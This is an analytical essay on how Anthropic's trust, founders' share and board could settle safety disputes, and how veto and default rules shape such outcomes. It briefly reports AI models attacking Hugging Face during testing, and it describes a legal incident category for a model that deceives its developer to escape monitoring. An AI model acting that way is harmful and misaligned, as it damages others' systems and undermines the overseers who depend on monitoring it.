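Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can choose four of the company's seven directors, and those four could halt a model's release or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust cannot do either itself. On paper, it could win a dispute with Amodei if it keeps its seats filled, finds directors willing to act and survives any attempt to abolish it. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release but has no say over who runs the company.

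### The trustees and their one share

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide to the company's charter before it sold shares to the public, the trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Amodei has no known power to appoint or remove them. However, the trust agreement was not public when loops wrote in early October, and it may contain other rules about who can serve.

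In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) names the four trustees in office in late October, when the fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

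Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four built their reputation in AI safety. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust once had more technical expertise. In December 2023, TheWrap listed Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, among the trustees.

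Trustees choose their own successors, but they can still have ties to the company. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes to work at the company may hesitate to confront its chief executive, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient. His departure also left only three trustees for a time. If they decided by majority, two people could have picked most of Anthropic's board.

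The trust's Class T stock, now a single share, has no expiry date. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it went public, calls the directors the trust chooses "Class T directors". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the same filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

Trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions. loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares, but does not include an ordinary product release among them. Notice gives the trustees time to alert their directors, but does not let them veto the action.

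### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders own little of the company compared with most technology founders. Amodei holds about 2%, according to Weinberg and Pau. If there had been no special stock, outside investors could have outvoted the founders in electing the directors whom the trust does not choose.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes through the only share of Class F stock, which belongs to a company they own called Founder LLC. That percentage stays the same however much new stock Anthropic issues. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9%.

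Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority directs all of the share's votes, so four people can decide any general vote. Without a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder keeps a vote even after giving away 98%.

The founders also own Class A shares. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian news report from shortly before the offering, said they would together hold about 22% of the class afterwards. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the general vote: 50.1% from Class F, plus 22% of the remaining 49.9%.

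The trust (Class T) has four directors and the founders (Class F) have three, and neither side can vote out the other's. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have only two of the seven Class F votes, so he does not control that class alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Elon Musk. Four co-founders voting together could remove Amodei from the board, but he would remain chief executive until the board dismissed him.

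### Counting the votes for a dismissal

Three people held the trust's seats on the board in October 2026: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. None is an Anthropic founder or a relative of Amodei. The fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The Amodei siblings hold two of the other three seats, and Daniela chairs the board. Yasmin Razavi held the third seat for the preferred stockholders before the offering. The founders and Class A stockholders now elect the director for that seat.

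If the trustees wanted Amodei dismissed, they would have to persuade their directors or replace them. Any replacement would also have to judge whether removing him was right for the company, so the trustees could not order his dismissal.

The table assumes that a dismissal needs more votes for it than against it, and that everyone outside the trust's group opposes it.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
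|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats are full and the trust's directors agree | 4 | 3 | Amodei is out |
| One of the trust's directors sides with Amodei | 3 | 4 | He stays unless the trust replaces that director |
| One of the trust's seats is vacant | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| One of the trust's seats is vacant and Amodei may not vote | 3 | 2 | Amodei is out |

The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is empty. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei would surely have a conflict in a vote on his own job, but a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway. His casting vote could decide a dispute over safety policy. The trust can avoid this problem by filling its seats promptly.

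The trust may also lack full control of the fourth seat. thezvi describes one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than the rest. If the trust needed anyone else's agreement to fill that seat, it could count on only three of seven votes.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval from either 61% of directors or the preferred stockholders' director for decisions listed in an unpublished agreement. The trust's four directors make up only 57% of the seven-member board, so even if united they would have needed a fifth vote or that director's approval. It is not publicly known whether the list included dismissing the chief executive. loops found that the rule was no longer in the charter by the time Anthropic amended it in September 2026. A private agreement with investors may have kept some special powers for the preferred stockholders' director, but such agreements usually end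 when a company goes public.

The trust's directors could also prevail without dismissing Amodei. A board can give its chief executive instructions, so four directors could vote to delay a model or require stricter testing. This would be much less disruptive than dismissal, which they would need to consider only if he disobeyed. The trust and Amodei are not deadlocked in the strict sense, because the trust can choose a board majority with the power to settle the dispute.

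### Would a dismissal last?

If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, he would not automatically leave the board, because the founders' votes determine who holds his seat. He could still attend meetings that his sister chaired. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Whether Amodei kept his vote would therefore depend largely on how the LLC's rules treat a chief executive whom the board dismissed without accusing him of serious misconduct. Even without him, the other six founders would control the Class F share.

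Anthropic's directors would have some advantages that OpenAI's lacked in 2023. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could survive a long dispute with investors. It also buys computing power from several suppliers, and thezvi, quoting The Wall Street Journal, lists planned spending of $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. None of them has as much leverage over Anthropic as Microsoft had over OpenAI. Anthropic also has about 5,300 employees, compared with OpenAI's 770 at the time, and a rival would struggle to hire them all in a weekend.

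A few hundred researchers could do Anthropic enormous damage by leaving for a rival, and they might well follow the founders. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that its structure did not rule out a crisis like OpenAI's.

### Who can overrule the trust?

A large majority of stockholders can change or end the trust. The trust's designers regard this stockholder override as a failsafe in case the trustees misuse their power or the experiment goes wrong. Fortune (2026) calls it a "kill switch".

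The reported threshold for overriding the trust is 85% of voting power, but it is unclear which votes count. The charter before the offering contained no override, according to loops. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so the override must be in the trust agreement.

The founders' strength varies greatly with the counting rule, so the table applies the 85% threshold to three possibilities. The last row uses the founders' holdings listed by Financial Express and includes Class N stock, which belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google.

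| What counts toward the 85% | Founders' combined share | Could the founders block an override? | Support they would need from other holders to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general votes, including Class F | About 61% | Yes, if four of the seven agree | About 61% of the remaining votes |
| Class A votes only | About 22% | Yes, if at least five vote together | About 81% of the remaining votes |
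| Class A and Class N shares | About 10% | Not without allies | About 83% of the remaining shares |

The last possibility seems the least likely because Class N stock ordinarily has no votes. Under either of the other possibilities, outside investors could not abolish the trust if all the founders objected, and the founders could not abolish it alone.

The offering created Class E stock, which gives employees other than the founders votes on a few special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. From a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, employees' special votes must count toward an override, and the threshold may no longer be simply 85% of ordinary votes.

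This would be a serious weakness in a dispute with the chief executive. When OpenAI's staff wanted Sam Altman back, they could only threaten to leave. If Anthropic's staff reacted the same way, they and the founders might be able to abolish the trust and stay. The founders could then use their 50.1% to elect directors who would bring Amodei back, unless the charter fills the trust's old seats another way. KSL reports that the company has planned for the loss of the Class T stock, and that directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose.

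#### Failsafe or fatal flaw?

As Anthropic explained in 2023, directors usually answer to stockholders through elections, legal duties and, often, pay in stock. These incentives work well when a company's mistakes mostly hurt its owners, but badly if an AI model could hurt millions of people who own no shares. Anthropic therefore wanted most of its directors to be chosen by people who would not profit from a risky release.

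The override limits what those people can do if they are foolish or reckless. Fried and Reiter think this makes Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, according to Fortune, though they do not think it has resolved the tension between mission and investors.

Skeptics think the same clause is why the trust may not matter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the trust could choose a majority of directors, argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. This objection was hard to answer because the trust agreement was secret. loops raises a related concern that a separate voting agreement, also unpublished in October, might require the trust to choose particular directors.

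The founders' share has weakened part of the skeptics' case, because investors who wanted faster releases would now struggle to abolish the trust without the founders' help. But the trust is most likely to confront the founders themselves, since one is the chief executive and another chairs the board. The trust is therefore much less protected in a dispute with Anthropic's leaders than in one between those leaders and investors.

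The trust still has some power. Four directors can vote in an afternoon, while an override would require the founders to win over thousands of employees or stockholders. Amodei also has reason to avoid a fight he might win only by publicly dismantling the safeguard that Anthropic presents as proof of its good intentions. The trust would be much stronger if some founders agreed with it. Four of them could keep the Class F share from being voted for an override, and researchers might listen to a co-founder sooner than to a former central banker.

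### What the trust has done so far

The trust's main known acts are its appointments to the board. Narasimhan joined in April 2026, giving it a full set of four directors, but Kreps left in May and the number fell back to three, so the trust's majority apparently lasted a few weeks. There is no public sign that the trustees have ever removed a director or tried to have Amodei dismissed.

Trustees also give advice. They often attend board meetings and discuss policy and safety, according to Weinberg and Pau. They reportedly advised on the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model so capable at cybersecurity that Anthropic gave only selected users access. This suggests managers consult the trustees on important decisions, but it isn't evidence that the trustees changed this one. Amodei cites the delay of Mythos as evidence that Anthropic will accept costs for safety, so he and the trustees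 may have agreed.

#### The 2026 change to the scaling policy

A harder test came in February 2026, when Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it could not make a model acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the new version abandons those unilateral commitments (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

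The change fits Anthropic's wider position. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but thinks that the whole industry has to slow AI development together. A developer that stops alone might only hand the lead to less careful rivals. But a promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic gave up the promise as competition became fiercer. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for its principles, including strict filtering of biological information and its dispute with the US defense department. Those decisions are evidence of good faith, but they do not replace a commitment to stop.

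The trust's part in the change is unknown. Under the 2024 version of the policy, amendments needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust, so the trustees should have heard about the proposal. They may have supported it, or objected and lost. Since Narasimhan had not yet joined, the trust seems to have had no more than three directors on the board that February, too few to outvote the others. Anthropic has not published minutes of the consultation, which would show whether the trustees resisted.

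A similar proposal today would be a better test of the trust's influence, because if all four of its seats were full, its directors could reject the change without anyone else's support.

#### Safety and nominating committees

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both owe their seats to the trust, and Narasimhan's company has long dealt with regulators who can keep a product off the market. Neither is an AI researcher, however. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's is not publicly known to have that power. The full board could grant it, with four votes if the board decides by simple majority. The trust would then have a way to stop a model without first confronting Amodei over his job.

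Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors. As a controlled company, Anthropic does not need to make its nominating committee fully independent, and that committee includes Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, according to KSL. The trust does not have to elect the people she prefers, but its part-time trustees may rely on the committee to find candidates. She could then influence who has the power to dismiss her brother.

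### When the founders leave

The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Straits Times, describing a draft of the filing, reported that founders' successors also count toward that minimum. If the final rules kept that provision, the share could outlast the careers of the people who now control it.

Employees' Class E votes end at the same time, while the trust's Class T share continues. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trust would still choose most of the board, and no other group would have a guaranteed majority of general votes. But it would lose the founders' protection against outside investors. If 85% of Class A votes were then enough for an override, the holders of those votes could abolish the trust.

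Anthropic's directors now face election together, but after the founders' share ends they would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but it could also make it harder for the trust to remove directors. In Delaware, stockholders can normally remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If Anthropic's charter did not preserve the trust's broader power of removal, and the trust's directors refused to act against a chief executive, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace them.

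## Is deadlock worse than a board that never objects?

OpenAI's safety committee has asked for at least two delays without any known fight with Sam Altman, and Anthropic's trustees are not known to have overruled anyone. This record may reassure people who, like Fried and Reiter, fear that safety boards will do too much and wreck their companies. Others fear that money, employees and competitors will wear the boards down, so that they do too little.

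### What a silent board gives up

In the earlier example with two vetoes, safeguards range from 0 to 10, the chief executive wants 3 and the board wants 7. If the board never objects, the chief executive sets the policy at 3.

| Existing policy | Board never objects | The two sides reach a deal | They fail to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | No deal is possible | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 to 7 | 9 |

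In these cases, if the existing policy is too lax even for the chief executive and the board holds out for more, deadlock leaves weaker safeguards than a silent board would. Otherwise, deadlock keeps stricter safeguards in place. If the default rule is that no model is released without approval, failure to agree on a new model results in a policy of 10, which is stricter than even the board wants.

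The example leaves out everyone outside the company. A stalled developer might lose its researchers and customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, and its own strict policy would then protect few people.

### How a board comes to do too little

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies' tendency to shed social commitments under market pressure. They imagine a bidder who offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by making it more harmful. Many shareholders would prefer to keep the company clean, but each has too few votes to affect the result, so they feel no responsibility for it and sell. Directors who foresee this adopt the harmful strategy themselves to keep control.

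*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong group. They shielded their boards from shareholders but gave stock to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profits as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withholding work or computing power that it cannot replace.

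Owning stock changes what employees want. People who live on a salary may lose their jobs if a risky strategy fails and gain little if it succeeds, so they have reason to prefer caution. Stock gives them a share of the gains. A sale of OpenAI employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. According to the chapter, startups pay in stock because they lack cash. Anthropic no longer lacks cash, but its employees already own stock and competitors would still offer it.

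The chapter describes its account of OpenAI's 2023 crisis as speculative, and some employees signed the letter for reasons other than money. Its point about lawsuits against Anthropic's trustees is stronger. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and some large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. Stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but they would be very unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a dangerous product that made money. The threat of a lawsuit therefore pushes trustees toward doing too little.

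Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew lessons from OpenAI's crisis. Matteo Gatti sets out two of its main arguments in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. One is that a company's rules do not bind people who leave, so Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders by hiring Altman and his team. The other is that a company with an airtight ban on pursuing profit would raise less money than competitors with vaguer rules. If so, the strictest structures may never govern a leading developer.

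Tallarita still wants companies to experiment. According to Board Agenda, he recommends directors with more "cognitive distance", meaning they see the risks of AI differently from the people who build it. He also hopes companies can find ways to make safety profitable. But he thinks governments must eventually take over, because a board may be unable to "pull the plug" on an AI system that is already out of control.

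The Harvard chapter considers giving employees more stock if the company meets safety goals. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over pay. Such awards also typically run for three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. Companies could instead pay staff in cash borrowed on terms that penalize the company for abandoning its mission, but few investors may want to lend on those terms.

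OpenAI's planned share sale could clearly test the theory. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that if OpenAI's structure lowered its valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement. A request to weaken the safety committee for that reason would be a public example of amoral drift.

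### Developers where one side always wins

Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind cannot have this kind of deadlock, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control the votes at their companies and Alphabet controls Google DeepMind.

Hart and Zingales recommend unequal voting shares as one defense against amoral drift, because a founder whom nobody can outvote can refuse a harmful bid. Such a founder could also halt or release a dangerous model in an afternoon, though employees who disliked a halt could still leave. Unequal votes protect the founder's goals, which may or may not include safety.

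Google DeepMind has internal councils that review the safety of its work. Their members are insiders, so they probably understand the models better than a part-time trustee would. But they work for the company whose plans they review, and Alphabet's management can overrule them. The councils are not publicly known to have stopped a release that management wanted. Meta's Oversight Board is independent of Zuckerberg in its rulings, but it reviews decisions about posts on Meta's social networks and has no veto over new AI models.

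Directors at all three companies still have a legal duty to monitor serious risks. Regulators, courts, customers and staff can also apply pressure. None of these checks depends on a safety board, and most work only after someone outside management learns of a problem. The lack of public boardroom fights at these companies is therefore not evidence that their models are safer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

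The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February 2026. The company's contracts with the department had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said officials had threatened to stop using Anthropic's models and to label the company a "supply chain risk". They had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to remove its safeguards. He published his refusal on February 26.

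The next day President Donald Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from federal systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. The department confirmed the designation by letter on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to challenge the designation in court, apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post, and offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the department found a replacement.

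The government had made the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged each separately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court ruled for the company in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for speaking out. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to it.

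The Washington judges held that the designation depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They did not doubt the company's good intentions. If the ruling stands, a safety board that ordered similar restrictions could expose its company to the same penalty. A board can therefore face pressure to do too little from a government as well as from investors.

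Anthropic's investors were divided. Many backed the company's position, but of the six Fortune (2026) spoke with, one said that he "did not agree" with it and another was disappointed that the dispute had become public.

### Did conviction matter more than structure?

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Goldblatt uses this dispute to test OpenAI's structure, which he argues "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, and its rules protect directors who sacrifice some profit for that purpose. OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, so the same rules now protect directors who sacrifice some of the mission. Delaware law also lets companies shield directors from paying damages for careless decisions. Goldblatt adds that there is no clear standard for judging how directors balance profit against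 such a broad mission.

That last criticism is too strong for safety decisions, since OpenAI's directors may not weigh stockholders' profits when they make them.

Goldblatt is more persuasive about the triggers. A committee that approves releases has an obvious moment to act. It may have no such moment when commercial pressure builds slowly, when a government makes a demand, or when a chief executive acts without asking. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had sought approval to release them.

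Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" explains why OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently in the Pentagon dispute. In his reading, OpenAI did not visibly resist despite having the most elaborate structure in the industry, while Anthropic had a less elaborate structure but a leader willing to risk the company.

OpenAI disputes that it gave in. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic's, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions. The company says it can enforce them because its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff involved. Fortune (2026) had reported that the government was willing to put OpenAI's limits in the contract.

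But OpenAI's contract also allows "all lawful purposes", the standard Amodei had refused for Anthropic. He had objected that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The contract language OpenAI first published did not mention purchased data. An amendment announced days later, on March 2, bars the department from deliberately using such data to track Americans. The limit on autonomous weapons still applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

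The dispute is also a poor test of safety boards because neither company's board is known to have played a part. OpenAI's account of the agreement does not mention its safety committee. The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust did not become a majority until April. Amodei was resisting a government, and nobody inside Anthropic is known to have tried to overrule him. His refusal cannot show what would happen if a chief executive wanted to drop a safeguard over the board's objections.

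Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* draws nearly the opposite lesson to Goldblatt's. It describes Anthropic as mainly pursuing a social mission, and OpenAI as now mainly earning money for a charitable parent. This understates the OpenAI Foundation's power over safety. Still, the legal protection that a public benefit corporation gives its directors may have helped Amodei a little. Minutes from both companies' board meetings that February would show whether the directors shaped either decision or were only told about it.

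A leader's convictions are hard to separate from a company's structure, since Anthropic's founders created the trust because of their beliefs about AI. Leaders also act on their convictions selectively. In the same month that Amodei defied the Pentagon, Anthropic, with the same leader and structure, dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally if it could not make a model acceptably safe. Amodei may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but a company that relies on its leader's convictions has no protection when they change.

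A strong leader can do a safety board's job only while they are in charge and want to do it. Fried told Gioino that a governance arrangement has to work for decades, so its designers should imagine successors who are "not as congenial". He was warning about mission guardians, but the advice applies equally to chief executives. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who were both at OpenAI during its crisis, did not give their own companies mission guardians, perhaps because they distrust the structure or because they trust themselves.

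### Does delay help when rivals continue?

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because "unguarded" rivals will take the opportunities they give up. OpenAI's agreement, signed a day after Amodei's refusal, seems to fit this prediction. Gioino also quotes Fried as saying that needing a trust's support can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

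But the refusal may have improved the terms that OpenAI accepted. The March amendment covered purchased data, an issue Amodei had raised publicly four days before. OpenAI says the department had never planned mass domestic surveillance, so the department might have agreed to the wording anyway. Anthropic also gained customers. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% after the deal, and that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. A board that quietly delayed a model would not gain customers this way.

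The value of a delay also depends on where the danger comes from. If one model is unusually deceptive, shelving it removes that danger whatever competitors do. If the danger is an ability that every leading developer will reach within months, one developer halting only postpones the danger. The extra months may still help if other companies use them to prepare defenses.

### Can an unused veto change anything?

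Fried thinks Anthropic's stockholder override works without anyone using it, because trustees who fear dismissal will not go too far. The same reasoning applies to a safety board's veto. In the earlier example, a chief executive starting from a policy of 9 would propose 5, the lowest the board would accept. Outsiders would see only that the board had approved another proposal.

This works only if the chief executive believes the board would refuse. A chief executive who expects the directors to give way under pressure from staff and investors will propose 3, and the public record will look the same either way. Drafts of safety plans could show the difference, if managers had strengthened them because they expected the committee to object. An occasional refusal, even over a minor product, would make the threat more believable.

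## Which decision rules settle a safety dispute?

A chief executive who expects the safety board to object also needs to know what effect an objection would have. Depending on the company's rules, it might block a model permanently, delay it for a week or send the question to somebody else. These rules can favor one side before anyone has argued about a particular model.

### One dispute in numbers

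Suppose a developer has finished a model and the safety board wants ten more days of testing. Each day of delay does 1 unit of harm, so the full delay would do 10. The tests would remove the risk of an accident that does 400 units of harm. The board puts this risk at 5%, so it thinks the tests would prevent 20 units of harm on average. The chief executive puts the risk at 1%, so the tests would prevent only 4 units on average, less than the delay would cause.

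The tests break even at a risk of 2.5%, because 2.5% of 400 is 10. Both sides accept this arithmetic and disagree only about a fact, whereas in the earlier example with two vetoes they wanted different levels of strictness.

| Rule | What happens | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|
| No release without approval | The model waits until the board agrees, so the tests go ahead | The board |
| Release unless vetoed | The tests go ahead if the board objects in time; otherwise the model goes out untested | The board if it acts in time, and otherwise the chief executive |
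| Ten-day suspensive veto | The model waits ten days and then goes out | The board if the tests run during the delay, and otherwise neither side |
| An arbiter who puts the risk at 3% | The arbiter expects the tests to save 12 units and orders them | The board, if the model waits for the ruling |

Real disputes can be harder than this, because the company pays for the delay while other people would suffer much of the harm. A chief executive who counted only a quarter of the harm, or 100 units, would agree to the tests only if the risk were at least 10%. They would therefore refuse even if they accepted the board's estimate of 5%.

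### What happens when nobody agrees

If the default rule is no release without approval, the chief executive could refuse to run the tests and hope that the board gives way. The chief executive puts the loss from agreeing to the tests at 10 units, and the loss from a stalemate that ends in an untested release at 1 unit a day plus 4 for the remaining risk. Holding out is therefore worthwhile only if the board will give way in less than six days.

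This default can give a board more power than its arguments justify. A chief executive who expected the board to hold out for a month would agree to 20 days of tests, even if 10 were enough.

A united board that objects in time gets the same ten days of tests whether the default is no release without its approval or release unless it vetoes. The two defaults lead to different results when the board is late, badly informed or split. If six directors divide three to three, they can neither approve the release nor veto it, so the model is released only if the default is release unless vetoed.

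The default therefore determines who bears the losses from a stalemate. The company loses 1 unit for each day it delays the model's release. If it releases the model, it avoids that loss, but the public bears most of the expected harm, which totals 4 units by the chief executive's estimate or 20 by the board's.

American drug law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960, the FDA gave reviewer Frances Kelsey an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors linked it to severe birth defects in late 1961. The next year Congress changed the default by requiring companies to get FDA approval before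 selling a new drug. Under the newer default, patients may die while they wait for a drug that works.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers release a new model without anyone's permission, but it requires them to publish a report on the model before or at the time of release. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the full text.

### Deciding what counts as a safety matter

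A board that can veto only safety decisions needs a definition of which decisions those are. In the example, the chief executive might describe the ten days of tests as a scheduling question. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security." Ben & Jerry's directors fought Unilever for years over the limits of a "social mission."

A written definition can exclude the event that people had in mind, as SB 53 did. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The state said that the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four categories of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over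 $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Lawmakers deliberately narrowed the law. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a change that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The law also defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the theft damages property but injures nobody, it is a critical safety incident in the chapter that protects whistleblowers but not in the one that requires reports.

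A broader definition would have caught the Hugging Face attack, but it could also let a safety board claim authority over almost everything a developer does. It may be better to let the board decide provisionally whether something is a safety matter and have a third party review the decision later. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes something similar for the written principles that guide a model's behavior. A standing internal court would interpret vague rules and publish its reasons, and its rulings would guide later cases. The same method could gradually settle what "safety" covers in a company's charter, although the court's members would depend on the company for their jobs and budget.

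### Vetoes that run out

A suspensive veto delays a decision for a fixed time and then lapses. The House of Lords has had only this power over most British laws since 1911, and since 1949 the delay has been about a year. The House of Commons overrode the Lords in 2004 to ban hunting wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales.

In the example, a ten-day veto gives the board enough time for the tests, which take ten days, but the staff who would run them work for the chief executive. If the staff don't run the tests, the developer loses 10 units and the risk is as high as before. This is the worst outcome for both sides, with a total expected loss of 30 units by the board's estimate and 14 by the chief executive's.

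Once the board has used its veto, the chief executive should want the tests, because they would add nothing to the loss from the delay and would save 4 units. But the chief executive might still refuse, either for fear that the results would support a demand for more time or to teach the board that its vetoes achieve nothing. A board with a suspensive veto therefore also needs the power to order tests.

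The length of the delay matters too. If the tests overrun by two days, the veto lapses before the results arrive. A five-day veto would mean a loss of 5 units, and it would bring no benefit if half-finished tests provide no information.

A time limit gives each side a reason to wait instead of bargaining. A chief executive who can release the model on day eleven has little reason to offer a compromise on day eight. The board may also save its veto until the night before a launch, when a delay does the most harm, even though the tests could have been run weeks earlier without delaying anything. Requiring the board to object within a few days of seeing the first test results would prevent such last-minute vetoes.

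The rule for what happens when a deadline passes determines which side gains from waiting. An American president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it to Congress. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and cannot receive it back, in which case the bill fails. The president can therefore block a bill near the end of a session by doing nothing. A chief executive could block a board's safety proposal in the same way if it expired after ten days without a reply.

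### Overrides and casting votes

A supermajority override lets a large majority overturn a veto. Congress can override a president's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but has done so for fewer than one in ten of the bills presidents have returned.

Suppose a developer's safety committee vetoes the release in the example, and the full board can overrule it. The seven directors put the risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Four of these estimates are below the break-even point of 2.5%, so four directors would vote to release the model. Under simple majority rule, their votes are enough to override the veto. If an override needs five votes, the veto stands and the tests go ahead unless the four can persuade the director who puts the risk at 3%.

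If overturning a safety veto takes only a few directors' votes, the chief executive's allies can overturn any veto. If it takes many, a few directors can block a release that most of their colleagues support. The result also depends on who appoints the directors and whether absent directors are counted in the total. If they aren't, one side can call a vote while its opponents are traveling. Anthropic's stockholder override is more drastic because it can end the authority of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of reversing one decision.

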